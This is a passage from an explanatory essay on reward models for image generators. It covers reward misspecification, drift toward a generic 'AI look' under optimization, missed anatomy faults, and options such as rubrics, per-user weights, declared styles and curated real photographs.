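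A declared house taste excludes more people, but users know what they are getting and can choose another generator. That choice helps less when one generator is built into a product that people use for everything. Krea has moved away from one strong taste. Black Forest Labs called FLUX.1 Krea "opinionated", but Krea now says it wants tools that feel "unopinionated", and it lets users of Krea 2 set the style with reference pictures.

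### When everyone agrees and the reward still fails

A reward model can also fail when its raters agree completely. In an invented example, people's liking for glowing light in a picture is $x - x^2/10$, where $x$ is the amount of glow. The training pictures have between 0 and 4 units of glow. More is always better within that range, so every rater correctly picks the picture with more. A reward model that extends this trend will keep rewarding extra glow, but people's liking peaks at 5 units and returns to zero at 10, the same as for a picture with no glow.

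Better calibration wouldn't change any labels in this dataset. The developer needs new labels on pictures the generator is making now, including some with too much glow.

Real generators behave similarly. Those trained on HPSv2 tended to add ornaments and light effects that raised scores without improving the pictures. Those trained on HPSv3 did this less, but HPSv3 has not solved the problem. When Maerten and colleagues optimized prompts with HPSv3 or Q-Align, the pictures drifted towards a generic, oversaturated "AI look", and viewers liked them less than the originals.

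Random errors in the reward can't easily explain that result. Suppose a reward is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both vary equally. The highest reward among 20 pictures will then be about 2.6 standard deviations of quality above the average reward. Half of that lead will be error, and the other half will be a real improvement. For the winner to be worse than the original, the features that raise the reward have to lower the quality people see.

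All the reward models in the study used the same method of rewriting prompts, so that method is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may be the generator. Training on HPSv3 improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in the experiments described earlier, but FLUX.2-dev is a stronger generator with fewer obvious faults to fix, so optimization may have had little left to change except the style.

A standard can also leave out a criterion. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt adherence can produce pictures that look fine at first glance but have extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose AI judges often missed these faults, so the team trained a separate reward model to detect them. This helps with faults that developers already know about, but a generator may still produce others that no reward covers.

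### Keeping a shared standard without a single taste

One option is to use a rubric for everything raters can check and a personal model for the rest. The developer first rejects pictures that lack a requested mug or show a sixth finger, then ranks the others by the user's predicted taste. The order matters because a personal model of aesthetics can give a high score to a picture that doesn't match the request. One prompt in the PAMELA study asked for giant mossy rocks floating in the clouds, "inspired by surrealist art". Optimization moved the picture away from a stylized digital painting and towards realistic textures and lighting. Maerten and colleagues present this as evidence that people prefer realism, but the change might not suit a user who wanted the painting.

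The main weakness of this approach is that personal models are only modestly accurate. With 15 ratings from a new user, the PAMELA model was right on 55% of the pairs people disagreed on. That accuracy may not justify collecting the ratings or personal details such as age and nationality.

A simpler alternative is to keep one set of scores and give each user their own weights. In the example of the three red mugs, the same scores put image A ahead with prompt-first weights and image B ahead with equal weights, so two users could each get the picture that suits them. Raters would still be calibrated to agree that a mug is missing and that the light in B is lovely, but nobody would have to agree on which matters more.

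Five weights are also much easier to learn from a few choices than a full model of someone's taste, and the user can read and correct them. But the weights cover only what the rubric names. If the rubric counts film grain as an artifact, a user who likes grain can only reduce the weight on artifacts, and will then also get more smears and seams. Private taste in abstract art may depend mostly on features that no rubric lists.

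Both approaches require the developer to record which rater made each choice. Without this record, a method such as Adaptive-DPO can only give an unusual label less weight, whether it came from a mistake or from a minority taste.

A developer can also offer several declared styles, each rated by a small group who agree on an art direction, and let the user pick one. Lee, Millon and colleagues (2026), in *Krea 2*, released a raw version of the generator so that other people can teach it their own styles by training small add-ons. Combining the styles in a single model is harder. Lee and colleagues merged versions of Krea 2 trained separately for different visual domains, but merging helped less late in training, as improvements in one version began to conflict with those in another.

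In Krea 2, users can show what they want with reference pictures instead of choosing from a fixed menu. They can supply one or more pictures, set how strongly each should influence the result, and choose how much a batch should vary. The system then doesn't have to predict the preference they have shown. This suits people who know what they want and can find an example of it, but it probably does less for someone who types a short prompt and takes the first result.

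Real images can replace some human judgements. A photograph of a hand shows correct anatomy without a rater scoring it, and photographs include the blur, grain and awkward framing that training with reward models tends to remove. Lee and colleagues kept AI-generated images out of Krea 2's pretraining data because even a small proportion biased the model's output. They used automatic aesthetic scores, which can mark down deliberate blur, only to remove extremely poor images. For fine-tuning, they chose a small set of beautiful images by hand because they had found that, beyond a certain amount, quality mattered far more than quantity.

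Someone still has to choose those images, so this method replaces the raters' taste with the curator's. A collection of good photographs also doesn't show which of two flawed generated images is better. Pairing each photograph with a generated version of the same scene, as in part of HPDv3, does indicate how the generator should improve. But if the photograph is always rated higher, the model may learn to favor photographs in general, which is little help to someone who asked for a minimalist drawing.
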